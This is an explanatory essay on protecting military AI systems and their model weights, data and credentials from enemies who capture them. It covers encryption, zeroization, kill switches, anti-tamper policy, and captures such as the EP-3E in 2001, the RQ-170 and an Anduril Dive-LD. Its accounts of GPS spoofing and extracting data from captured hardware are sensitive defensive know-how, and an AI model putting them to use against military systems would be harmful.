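# Designing military AI systems to fail safely when the enemy captures them

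## What an enemy gains from a captured AI system

Armed forces now run AI models on drones, missiles, field computers and soldiers' handsets. They lose many of these machines in combat, and the enemy recovers some nearly intact. A military AI system fails safely if an enemy who captures it learns little from it, cannot use it, and cannot get into the owner's other systems through it. Engineers work towards this with cryptography, tamper-resistant hardware, commands or timers that disable a lost device, and early decisions about what to put on the device. Cipher machines and nuclear weapons posed the same problem decades ago. With AI, the owner can also lose a trained model, which takes data and labour to produce but can be copied by anyone who can read it.

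The V2U, a Russian attack drone, shows what a captor may find. Ukraine's military intelligence service took one apart and listed its contents, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). The computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for running AI models outside data centres. The drone also contained a solid-state drive, a GPS module, a rangefinder, a Sony image sensor, and an engine and servos from China. The examiners assumed that it navigated by comparing its camera's picture with photographs of the terrain loaded before launch. A modem held a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so a pilot could also steer the drone over the local phone network.

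Other V2Us seem to have had different components. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Ukrainian analysts who found no parts for operator control in the V2Us they examined. The builds may have changed, but either way, the parts found in one wreck are not a reliable guide to the whole type.

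### What each part is worth to the captor

The airframe and electronics are the easiest things to copy. An adversary can reproduce a hardware design in weeks, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Often there is little to copy, because the parts are sold openly. Among 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems, CSIS traced about 69 percent of the memory hardware and 57 percent of the processors to companies headquartered in the United States. The captor may gain more by learning who the owner's suppliers are. Ukraine publishes what it finds on a sanctions portal. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) announced 35 more components,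 including a Jetson Orin from a new cruise missile.

Losing the model is more serious. RAND, an American research organisation, described a model's weights in 2024 as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities". A captor who can run a target-recognition model on a workbench can find out which vehicles it recognises and which camouflage or decoys defeat it, without waiting for the next attack. The software around the model can reveal some of this even if the weights stay hidden. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators could read the object-recognition code in one drone's wreckage because it was unencrypted.

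Knowledge of how to fool a captured model goes out of date. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets and keep retraining them as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. A captor who learns how to fool one version may have to start again with the next, provided that the owner replaces the model across the fleet.

A captor who obtains a model's weights and design can also run it on other hardware or retrain it for other targets. The value of doing so depends on what the captor could already get for free. Russian developers, for instance, build government and military applications on models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose makers have published the weights. Capturing a system built on one of these models yields only what the owner added by further training, but that addition can still be valuable. Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large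 labelled collection of battlefield footage, and it lets vetted companies train models on selected portions inside a protected environment so that the footage doesn't leave. A model trained there still contains some information from the footage, and the enemy may capture that model once it is used at the front line.

An enemy can learn from a captured drone's stored maps and routes, which are easy to overlook. A Ukrainian long-range drone may follow more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners set to steer it around Russian air defences, often using intelligence from allies. Anyone who reads that route learns where the planners believed the defences and gaps were. The drone also carries satellite and terrain data to match against its camera images.

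An enemy can also gain credentials, which are the keys, passwords or certificates that let a device or person into a network or service. A working credential can expose machines that the captor has never touched, so the owner can lose more than the captured airframe. Ukraine's battlefield information system, Delta, shows enemy positions on the phones and tablets of almost every unit commander, and the Ukrainian military increasingly requires drones to feed data into such systems. A captor with a valid credential might read the traffic or send false reports under the lost device's name. The owner can revoke the credential by declaring it no longer valid, but only after somebody notices the loss, and the revocation takes effect only on the servers and radios that the notice reaches.

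### A model on board or in a data centre

The owner can keep the model out of the captor's reach by running it in a data centre instead of on the drone. The drone sends its camera pictures there and receives instructions back, so the captor cannot recover the model's weights from the wreck. The drone still carries a radio, a credential for the remote service and whatever data it has stored.

Processing data away from the drone requires a radio link, which the enemy can jam by broadcasting strong radio energy on the drone's frequencies to drown out the genuine signal. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and a belt of electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide runs along the border. CSIS's interviewees estimated that ordinary strike drones succeed around 10 to 20 percent of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation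 around 70 to 80 percent. The gap may be smaller in practice, but it would have to be much smaller before fear of capture alone persuaded a commander to take the computer off the drone. *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that remote processing can also reduce speed and reliability, so for many applications the model has to be on board.

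*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats the choice between running a model on the drone and running it elsewhere as an unavoidable trade-off. The most capable models will probably need external computing power, and therefore a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models can run on the drone itself but do less. GovAI expects militaries to combine the two.

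For now, small drones run narrow models. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explained in June 2025 that a model trained for one predictable task, such as locking on to a target or navigating without GPS, needs little processing power or memory and no cloud. General-purpose models run into a drone's limits on weight, electrical power and memory. A model with N weights, each stored in b bits, occupies N × b / 8 bytes, so 8 billion weights at 4 bits each take up 4 gigabytes, and a model a hundred times larger takes up 400. A chip that can hold and run the larger model is heavier and more expensive, and it drains the battery faster. Large models are also too slow for many of a drone's tasks. GovAI therefore expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft and through remote computers, while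 mass-produced drones have simpler autonomy.

GovAI estimates that if hardware limits and efficiency trends hold, models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. This estimate covers only whether a drone can physically carry the model, not whether the model would fly and fight well enough. An enemy who captures a cheap drone today finds a narrow model that its owner may already have replaced. In a few years, a similar drone could contain a general-purpose model with uses far beyond drones.

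GovAI reports that the leading American AI developers may be unwilling to let their models run locally in combat zones because someone could steal the weights. Models with published weights avoid that risk, but the best of them come from China. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon, in which the company puts no models on edge devices, meaning computers that run a model on the drone, vehicle or handset itself. OpenAI's stated concern was the possible use of its models in autonomous lethal weapons, not capture, but the arrangement also means that an enemy who captures a device used under this agreement does not get OpenAI's weights.

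### Two sets of failures to avoid

A captured system should reveal little, be useless to the captor and give no access to other systems, but a design can achieve one of these aims and miss the others. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, requires a PIN code before each mission to switch on its targeting function, so someone who captures the drone without the code cannot use that function. The PIN by itself does not hide the model, the maps or the credentials from someone who removes the memory chip and reads it.

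The owner also needs the device to keep working in his own hands, and protections against capture can prevent that. A hard landing may trigger anti-tamper protection, the hardware and software that delays, detects or responds to attempts to open a device. A soldier may forget a code under fire. The US Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires both protection and reliability. Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms appropriate to the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", and the systems must be robust enough to limit both the probability and the consequences of failures. Under the directive, designers decide how to balance the two. An update was pending in 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

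### The basic tools

Encrypting stored data scrambles the contents of a drive or memory chip so that only someone with the right key can read them. Ukrainian manufacturers rely on encryption, and CSIS concludes that it significantly slows an adversary who wants to build an equivalent system, though the study gives no figure for the delay. A drone that starts up without human help must carry its own key, so whoever captures the drone also captures the key. Even a well-hidden key may leak through a side channel, such as small variations in the chip's power use. If an operator supplies the key before launch, the drone can hold it in memory that is erased when the power goes off.

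Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed by its owner or maker. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first program, which checks the next one, and so on up to the AI software. This makes it hard for a captor to load new software onto a drone and fly it for their own side, but it does not stop anyone from reading an unencrypted drive. A related technique, attestation, lets a distant party check a signed statement from the chip about what software the device is running.

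Zeroization is the fast erasure of cryptographic keys. Overwriting a drive of several hundred gigabytes takes minutes or hours, which is too long for a falling drone, but a typical key is only 32 bytes long. Once every copy of the key is erased, nobody can read the encrypted data left on the drive. A button, a tamper sensor or a radio command can trigger zeroization.

A kill switch disables a device on command. It suits a device that is still running and in contact, such as a stolen vehicle or a handset on a phone network. But an enemy, a supplier or a software fault could also trigger it on equipment that nobody has captured. It takes a separate calculation to work out how often that would have to happen before the switch did more harm than good.

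With expiring authorisation, a device stops working unless its owner renews its permission to operate, so no shutdown command has to reach the captor's workshop. But jamming routinely cuts off contact during battle. The VGI-9 has a cruise mode for this situation, which holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction so that it can cross a jammed zone and carry on beyond it. Permission that lapsed after a few seconds without contact would defeat that feature, while permission that lasted a month would leave the captor with a working device for a month. The device also needs a clock that the captor cannot set back.

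Unlike jamming, which drowns out a signal, spoofing sends a false signal or command that the receiver takes for a genuine one. A false satellite signal can mislead a drone about its position, and a false shutdown command could trigger a kill switch. To guard against false commands, designers make the device check a cryptographic signature on each one, but they must then protect the signing key.

### Why a remote wipe often fails

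Ordering a lost device to erase itself works only if someone on the owner's side knows it is lost, the order reaches it, and it has enough power to run its receiver and carry out the erasure. A crash can break the battery connection or the antenna. A drone that has come down behind a hill may be out of radio range, and a captor who expects a wipe order can remove the battery or put the wreck in a metal box that blocks radio signals. The memory chips need no power to keep their contents, and they often survive impacts that destroy the airframe.

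Some devices cannot receive a remote command to erase their data. The Insider reported that Ukrainian experts found no remote-control antennas on Russian attack drones that carried Jetson computers, and that the data on the computing module was unencrypted. The lack of an antenna made the drones harder to jam, but it very probably also left their makers unable to erase anything once a drone was down. Encrypting the data with a key that is lost when the power goes out would not have required a remote command.

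## The American spy plane in China in 2001 and the rules on tamper protection

A crew can destroy an aircraft's secrets by hand before the enemy reaches them, so the aircraft doesn't need to receive a wipe order by radio. The US Navy depended on this in April 2001, when one of its spy planes made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. By July, investigators from the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs American ciphers, had worked out what China could have learned. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked their top-secret report, *EP 3 Damage Assessment*. The Intercept published it in 2017 with *Burn After Reading*, an article that also draws on interviews with two of the crew.

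### Half an hour in the air

The aircraft was an EP-3E, a propeller plane full of receivers for radio and radar signals. It was carrying 24 people through international airspace off the Chinese island of Hainan when a Chinese fighter pilot made three close passes. On the third, his plane hit one of the EP-3E's propellers. The fighter broke in half and its pilot died. The EP-3E rolled almost upside down and fell about 14,000 feet before its commander, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained full control. He told the crew to prepare to bail out, and then to ditch in the sea, but he judged that the plane was unlikely to survive a ditching and headed for Lingshui air base on Hainan.

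By the investigators' timeline, the plane landed 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew stayed on board for about 26 more before Osborn ordered them out. The Intercept reports that the flight to Hainan took about 40 minutes. The crew spent the first several minutes getting ready to jump, and one of them recalled that only about 20 minutes remained when the destruction began. The investigators still concluded that there was enough time to throw every sensitive item out of the aircraft. That seems right at least for the computers, since four people at one open hatch threw out two laptops, a set of data tapes and a box of cipher keys.

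Destroying things by hand took longer and worked less well. The crew had no shredder, and their only axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long, meant for cutting a way out of the plane. They tore up paper and stretched the tape out of cassettes. They broke the displays and controls in front of them, but the tuners and signal processors, which mattered more, were sturdy and hard to reach. Someone used the metal box of cipher keys as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time gathering up the keys.

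The US Navy and NSA investigators pieced together what happened to the main items:

| Item on board | What the crew did | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cipher devices | Erased the keys and left the hardware intact | Low damage |
| Paper cipher keys and codebooks | Threw out about 95 percent and tore up the rest | Low damage, because the US soon replaced the keys |
| Portable computer for decoding military data links | Threw it on the floor | Medium damage; China could read everything on it |
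| Laptop with signals-analysis software | Stowed it, undamaged, in the galley | Medium damage; China could read everything on it |
| Communications supervisor's laptop | Hit it with the axe | Low damage, though China may have recovered some files |
| Three laptops for radar intelligence | Attacked them with the axe and threw two out | China could read the third, which held a worldwide list of radar sites |
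| Built-in radar receivers | Erased the memories and broke what they could reach | Competent engineers could work around the damage |

### What China could learn

The two computers with medium ratings, a portable computer and a laptop, came back from China with their hard drives shattered. The crew hadn't struck the laptop, and when a laboratory repeated their treatment of the portable computer, its drive survived. The investigators concluded that the Chinese had copied both drives and then broken them. An owner who recovers a captured machine with a ruined drive can't assume that nobody read it first.

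Along with the working programs, the laptop held their source code, tutorials and sample signals. The crew didn't need these to do their jobs, but Chinese engineers could have used them to change and extend the programs. The investigators recommended removing source code from all software sent into the field. Designers of AI systems can follow the same advice fairly easily, because a drone needs a trained model to recognise a vehicle, but not the training images or the software that retrains the model.

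The cipher devices were a much smaller loss, even though the Chinese got them in working order. The NSA designs such machines on the assumption that an enemy will eventually capture one. Messages are kept secret by the key, a string of random numbers that users normally change every day. The crew zeroized all 16 devices, and the investigators considered this completely effective. The torn paper keys were a greater worry. Some of the pieces did not come back with the plane, and American experts showed that strips torn in the same way could be reassembled. However, the NSA had replaced every key at risk except one within 15 hours of the landing.

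The exception was a worldwide key for checking that GPS data is genuine. Keys shared by many people take longer to revoke, and this one had 250,000 users, so replacing it took until 12 April. For those 11 days, China could have used the key to mislead GPS receivers, although the investigators found no sign that it did.

Replacing a key also doesn't protect messages the enemy has already recorded. If the Chinese had stored American radio traffic from 31 March and 1 April, and could piece the torn keys together, they could have read some of it. The NSA asked the network controllers what they had sent on those two days. It was a weekend, and the exposed traffic was low-level tactical reports that soon went out of date.

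The investigators rated the overall damage to American signals intelligence against China as low, and the damage to tactical collection by aircraft and ships as medium. On their scale, "low" meant that the US could recover with normal effort, "medium" that recovery would take a concerted effort, and "high" that the damage was probably permanent. They assumed that China would make full use of everything it found, so the ratings are pessimistic in that respect. But they also relied on an inventory that the crew had left in Okinawa, which was so sketchy that the investigators learned of some items only once the plane was back in the US.

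They were also writing soon after the landing. By July 2001, the US had seen no change in Chinese communications that it could trace to the landing. The Intercept notes that the journalist Seymour Hersh later reported much heavier losses, which American officials supposedly recognised only in late 2008, but Hersh did not explain what connected those losses to this aircraft.

A drone's AI model is more like the laptop than the cipher device. Its weights stay the same until someone retrains it, and the owner cannot revoke a copy that the captor has already made. Encrypting the weights makes the model more like the cipher device, provided that the key is gone by the time the captor opens the case. In 2001, the investigators named encryption as a promising way to make captured laptops useless.

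### Training and surplus material

The investigators called the lack of training the "primary cause" of the losses. Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in an airborne drill for destroying secret material. Fifteen had heard about the procedures without practising them, and eight had received no training at all. The crew did well in the same noise and shock at emergency procedures they had often rehearsed, such as preparing to bail out, which suggests that stress alone does not explain the failure. The squadron's written plan for emergency destruction was on the plane, but nobody looked at it.

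Confusion about whether the plane would ditch or land did at least as much harm as the blunt axe. Under the squadron's plan, a crew ditching in more than 6,000 feet of water should let the secret material sink with the aircraft. The officer in charge of communications intelligence thought the plane was about to ditch, so he or she decided to throw nothing out. The crew could barely hear announcements through their helmets, and nobody told that officer that Osborn had chosen to land. Several people saw secret papers going into a cabinet and doubted this was right but said nothing. On the ground, Osborn assumed the destruction work was finished and did not have the cabin searched.

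Some of the destruction worked against the crew, who threw away the pilots' emergency checklists along with the secret papers. They also cut the power to a satellite radio, which erased its frequencies and left the plane out of contact until after it landed, when an officer remembered the frequency and retuned the set. Automatic erasure can cause the same problem if it removes something the operator still needs.

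The Navy had suffered a worse loss in January 1968, when North Korean forces captured USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship. Her crew had about 20 to 40 minutes to destroy documents and equipment, partly under fire. They burned papers in waste bins until smoke filled the rooms, and threw only one bag overboard, into fairly shallow water. NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment* estimated that 50 to 80 percent of the secret documents were captured and that the crew had destroyed only about 5 percent of the intercept equipment. The North Koreans also questioned the technicians, whose explanations of the cipher machines saved them three to six months of study, according to Mobley (2015), in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*. The NSA's usual defence was that a captured machine is harmless without the current keys. Since 1967, however, a spy ring run by an American sailor, John Walker,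 had been passing keys to the Soviet Union, which could combine them with the captured machines. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* also records that investigators learned almost a year later that old keys, for November and December 1967, had still been on board, and that nobody had reviewed the messages they protected.

After the Pueblo's capture, the NSA began reviewing what its mobile collection units carried, to reduce the technical material at risk. Yet 33 years later, the EP-3E left Okinawa with far more than it needed. It had nearly a month's worth of keys that would not come into use until well after the flight, and study notes on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf. It also carried names, home addresses and social security numbers of intelligence staff who were not on the plane. Much of the surplus was on the computers, and neither the crew nor their support staff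 knew what was stored there. It included files from earlier missions and probably fragments of files that had been deleted but not overwritten.

Leaving such material behind is the cheapest protection the investigators proposed, and the only one that doesn't depend on what the crew do. They also wanted crews to load keys from a small electronic device that can be erased quickly. The squadron already owned some of these devices but had not put one on this flight. More generally, they advised the US to protect the information itself, through encryption and rapid overwriting, instead of relying on people to destroy equipment. A drone, such as the RQ-170 that Iran captured in 2011, has no crew aboard to do that anyway.

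### The anti-tamper policy

In 1999, two years before the collision, the Pentagon told the armed services to use anti-tamper techniques on critical technology, because an enemy might study any weapon that the US exported or lost in combat. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the examples of encrypting a program's instructions and covering a chip with an opaque coating that is hard to remove without wrecking the chip. Engineers can combine the two, so that a captor who gets through the coating finds encrypted data underneath. GAO warned that such techniques only delay or discourage a captor.

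The policy became a formal directive with the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), or Directive 5200.47E. It covers "critical program information" in American weapons and is meant to make it harder for a captor to develop countermeasures, acquire the technology or alter the system. How much protection a weapon needs depends on the damage its loss would do and on how exposed it will be. The directive calls for anti-tamper protection "when warranted", so a programme may conclude that it needs none.

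Each service designs and tests the protection for its own weapons and has it evaluated by people independent of the programme. The Secretary of the Air Force coordinates the work across the Pentagon and compares the services' plans to make sure that each technology has consistent protection across weapons. The NSA confirms that the encryption is as strong as the rest of the protection. A programme's anti-tamper plan must list its critical information and explain how the programme will protect that information, how it will test the protection and, where applicable, how the owner will manage the keys.

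That whole plan depends on what the programme has listed as critical. According to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, the programme manager approves the list first. The official who decides whether the programme can enter its next phase then approves it as part of the wider protection plan. The anti-tamper directive does not require anyone to protect items that are not on the list.

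### Disagreements about what is critical

In 2004, the Pentagon's handbook called a technology critical if its compromise would make a weapon less effective in combat, shorten its useful life or significantly change the direction of the programme. GAO found that managers applied this definition very differently. One listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another treated a whole system as one critical technology, which the agency divided into about 15. Two managers reported that they had none, until a Pentagon committee told them to reconsider. In another case, two services were using the same critical technology but only one had protected it, so an enemy could have learned about the protected weapon by studying the other.

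The problem remained four years later. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reported that the services could not agree on the terms. The Army counted a technology as critical program information only if it was state of the art. The Navy counted software as critical program information but put hardware in a separate category. The Navy was also building a database to show what every programme had listed, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency were not contributing to it.

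Four of the five programmes that had reached the stage of choosing techniques also found it hard to judge how much protection was enough. Some managers received contradictory intelligence about whether foreign countries could reverse-engineer their technology. Underestimating the threat would leave the weapon easy to study, while overestimating it would mean paying for protection they did not need. GAO asked for binding direction across the whole department, but the Pentagon disagreed, saying it was already revising a related policy. Directive 5200.47E, issued seven years later, assigns the cross-checking that GAO had found missing. GAO's findings predate the directive, so they cannot show how well it has worked.

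### Cost and delay

Most of the programmes GAO visited in its first audit had incurred higher costs from anti-tamper protection or expected to. One estimated that the protection had added 10 percent to its unit cost. Another needed $56 million, about 10 percent of its budget, and was waiting for separate funding before it started. A third expected to spend $87 million on protecting two technologies, half of it on tests, and estimated that the work might take five years. These figures come from a handful of programmes, and officials said they found it hard to separate anti-tamper costs from the rest of a weapon's budget.

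The techniques could also break the weapon. One programme tried a general-purpose protective coating, which made the system malfunction. A national laboratory's remedy then melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a different coating that worked. Another programme was waiting for a way to protect very small components, which researchers had promised for 2002 and then postponed to 2006. In the meantime, American personnel guarded the equipment and kept it in a locked room when it was abroad, but these measures cannot protect a weapon that flies over enemy territory.

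Protection cost less when designers planned for it from the start. Several of the programmes with the largest cost increases or delays had tried to add it during development or later. Planning early is difficult for makers of small military drones, who change designs quickly and buy many parts ready-made. Price is also an obstacle. A contractor on one programme estimated that protection would cost 3,372 dollars per unit in future production, which is little for an expensive missile but could exceed the price of a simple attack drone.

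### Model weights under these rules

Directive 5200.47E, as amended through December 2020, mentions neither AI nor model weights. It could still cover them, because a programme can list weights as critical information, but it gives managers no guidance on when to do so. It also sets no minimum time for which protection must keep a captor from extracting the weights, and does not require the device to encrypt them or erase their key. The Pentagon told GAO in 2007 that it was drafting classified guidelines on how much protection to use, so more specific, unpublished rules may exist.

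A manager applying the directive's two tests to a cheap attack drone would find exposure almost certain, since the enemy recovers many such drones. Losing the model could do little damage if it had a narrow task and the owner was about to replace it, so leaving the weights unprotected might be reasonable. That would change if the model also ran on more valuable aircraft. Each machine would carry an exact copy of the weights, so an enemy could study the cheap drone to learn how the expensive one recognised its targets. GAO's example of two services protecting the same technology unequally would be worse with a shared model, because the enemy could learn everything about the better-protected copy from the other one.

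Under the Army's interpretation in 2008, a manager might have left a model off the list if it was built on published weights, because the underlying technology was neither secret nor state of the art. But the owner's further training might still have needed protection.

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, ties its anti-tamper requirement to the consequences of interference with a weapon's operation. That clearly covers an enemy who alters a captured drone's software and uses it against its owner. Merely copying the model weights from a wreck does not obviously count as interference, so programmes would have to look to the separate anti-tamper directive for a reason to prevent it.

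## Two American drones captured by Iran in 2011 and 2026

In early December 2011, an American RQ-170 Sentinel stealth drone came down near the city of Kashmar, about 140 miles inside Iran. Lockheed Martin had built at most about 30 Sentinels, and the CIA was using this one to spy. Iranian television soon showed the drone almost whole, with a dent in its left wing and anti-American banners hiding its underside.

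In September 2026, Iran lifted another American drone out of the sea near the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle made by the Californian company Anduril. Anduril designed the Dive-LD expecting that some would be lost, unlike the RQ-170, a rare and secret aircraft whose loss was serious for the US. There is less evidence about both drones than about the spy plane in China, because the US has not recovered either drone to examine it.

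### How the RQ-170 came down

The US military first announced that it had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan. Officials then acknowledged that the drone belonged to the CIA and blamed a malfunction. The drone had taken off from Kandahar on a reconnaissance mission, according to Air & Space's *The Drone that Stalked Bin Laden*.

Iran claimed that its electronic warfare specialists had brought the drone down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gave the fullest version, in an interview with an anonymous engineer who was studying the captured aircraft. By this account, the Iranians jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. They then misled its satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its base in Afghanistan. To explain the banners, the engineer said that the landing site's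 altitude differed from the real base's by a few metres, which damaged the drone's underside.

A GPS receiver works out where it is by timing radio signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of one microsecond makes a satellite seem about 300 metres nearer or farther than it is. They are very weak when they arrive, so a transmitter close to the receiver can overpower them. Jamming leaves the receiver with no position, which the aircraft's computer can detect, while spoofing gives it a false position that looks normal. In 2003, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory warned that a skilled attacker could start by feeding the receiver its true position and then shift that position gradually.

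The US encrypts its military GPS signals, which makes them harder to forge than civilian ones. An attacker may still be able to mislead a receiver by rebroadcasting genuine signals. The engineer claimed that Iran had overcome the protection on the RQ-170's GPS, but gave no technical details that an outsider could check.

Robert Densmore, a former electronic warfare specialist in the US Navy, told The Christian Science Monitor that diverting a drone in this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) reported that other GPS specialists agreed it was technically possible but would not bet that it had happened. A senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and the legal and security site Lawfare published a sceptical comment.

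Two of the objections concern the aircraft itself. American aeronautical engineers argued that the RQ-170 steered mainly by inertial navigation, which tracks an aircraft's movements with its own sensors and needs no radio signals. This weakens the Iranian story but does not disprove it, because inertial errors grow over time and many aircraft use GPS to correct them. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) objected that the RQ-170's standard procedure after losing contact with its operators does not include landing by itself at its home base. The engineer's account depends on such a landing.

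The malfunction account has a gap too, because it does not explain how the drone reached the ground in such good condition. In *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2011) noted that the aircraft did not look as if it had crashed or been shot down, and that its fail-safe mechanisms should have brought it home. He doubted that a simple malfunction was to blame, but thought Iran could have taken control only if the drone's designers had made a serious security mistake. Dan Goure of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, concluded from the intact airframe that the cause was either an electronic attack or a fault in the command system. Some American officials said instead that the drone had broken into three pieces and that the Iranians had reassembled it for the cameras.

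Both sides could be partly right. For instance, Iran might have jammed the control link, and the drone might then have failed to follow its procedure for returning home. Flight data from the wreck might show what happened, but Iran does not appear to have published any.

If a drone is programmed to erase its keys when it detects that it is on the ground in enemy territory, an attacker could prevent the erasure by spoofing its GPS. The engineer's account of the RQ-170's capture is unproven, but if it is true, this safeguard would have erased nothing, because the drone's computer placed it in Afghanistan. The attacker would not have needed to forge commands on the control link either. A timer or a sensor inside the case does not depend on GPS in this way.

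### What Iran copied

In April 2012, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace division, announced that Iran was building a copy of the RQ-170 and recovering its data. According to NDTV, American officials had said that Iran would find the data and technology hard to exploit because of measures to limit the intelligence value of drones flying over hostile territory.

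Hajizadeh went further in February 2013, declaring the drone's data "fully decoded." Iran also released video, supposedly from the drone's memory, that appeared to show a landing at Kandahar. If the video did come from the memory, Iranian engineers could read at least some of the stored data, though not necessarily all of it. But Iran may have intercepted the video during transmission instead. A few years earlier, militants in Iraq had used cheap software to intercept live, unencrypted video from American Predator drones.

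The evidence that Iran copied the airframe is much better, though it took years to accumulate. In May 2014, Iran displayed a copy that people familiar with the RQ-170 judged to be only a static mock-up. Iran claimed that a copy made its first test flight that November. In 2016 it presented the Simorgh, a full-size copy, and the Saeqeh, a smaller drone of similar shape that could supposedly carry four guided bombs. Israel shot down a Saeqeh in February 2018. Israeli media reported that its design was largely based on the RQ-170, and Tomer Bar, a brigadier general in the Israeli Air Force, called it quite advanced and said it emulated Western technology.

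The Israeli evidence is stronger than Iran's displays because it comes from an opponent and the drone was flying on a real mission. It shows that Iran had built a working aircraft with the RQ-170's shape about six years after the capture. CSIS's estimate that an adversary can reproduce a hardware design in weeks was based on the much simpler drones used in the war in Ukraine. The United States has also reverse-engineered a captured or recovered airframe, Iran's Shahed-136, to make its LUCAS attack drone.

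The Saeqeh's outline does not show whether Iran copied the RQ-170's electronics, its software or the materials that help to hide it from radar. Engineers can measure a wing with the power off, but to copy a circuit board they must identify its chips and then buy or make equivalents. To reuse the software, they must read it out of memory, decrypt it if necessary and work out what it does. A tailless aircraft such as the Saeqeh needs a good flight-control system, but Iran had been building drones since the mid-1980s and could have developed one itself. An American chip in the wreckage would have been weak evidence of copying, since Russian drones contain many American chips that did not come from captured weapons.

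### The Dive-LD

The Dive-LD is 19 feet long and weighs about three tons. It can stay at sea for around ten days, dive to about 6,000 metres and carry different sensors for surveying the seabed, finding mines or gathering intelligence. Each one reportedly cost about $2.5 million in 2024, which Sandboxx, a military news site, compared to the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile.

On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had trapped one of America's "most modern" unmanned submarines in a complex dawn operation based on intelligence (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). The photographs supported at least the claim that Iran had the vehicle. *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* (Sutton, 2026) matched the hull, rudders and smaller details to Anduril's Dive-LD, and the company later confirmed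 the loss.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave a different account of the capture. Its spokesman, Tim Hawkins, said the drone had malfunctioned while surveying regional waters and had been "dead in the water" for more than a day (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*). He said it was an older model that had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar.

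These accounts can both be true, since Iran may have mounted a careful operation to collect a broken machine. They would conflict if Iran had caused the breakdown. On 6 September, the Revolutionary Guards announced an attack on an American unmanned submarine trying to enter the strait. Binnie points out in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* that the Guards did not connect that attack with the capture two days later. No public evidence shows that both incidents involved the same vehicle.

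"Older model" is also a relative term, since the Dive-LD entered service with the US Navy only in April 2025, 17 months before the capture. Hawkins may have meant that this was an early example of the type, but it could still have a lot in common with the ones in use.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems", but that the software has built-in defences (Stone and Jeans, 2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*). His assessment fits what is known about the RQ-170, but it is an outside expert's judgement, and no public test shows how long those defences would delay a well-equipped laboratory.

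The mechanical parts alone may be useful to Iran. Sutton says the Dive-LD is considerably more sophisticated than Iran's own underwater drones, at least two types of which Iran has already supplied to the Houthi movement in Yemen. Iran could also share what it learns with Russia or China. But Anduril built the vehicle largely from 3D-printed and commercially available parts, so the hull may contain few secrets. Sandboxx thought Iran might learn something about Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software, although most of it runs elsewhere.

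Seawater absorbs radio waves, so a submerged drone has to steer, avoid obstacles and respond to faults without a normal radio link. It therefore has to carry the software for those tasks, along with any AI models the software uses. Nobody has said publicly which models, if any, the captured vehicle contained. Its sensors are also uncertain. IntelliNews' *Iran’s IRGC says seized US underwater drone could not evade IRGC surveillance* (2026) notes that Anduril's published specifications do not establish what this particular vehicle carried.

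Iranian state media quickly claimed success. The day after the announcement, Press TV's *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) was presented as an account of what Iran had "actually gained", but its summary listed technology, navigation data and seabed intelligence that the capture "could expose". Almost two weeks later, Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026) quoted a Revolutionary Guards spokesman as saying that the engineering work had yet to begin. Iran does not appear to have published any findings since.

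### Designing for expected loss

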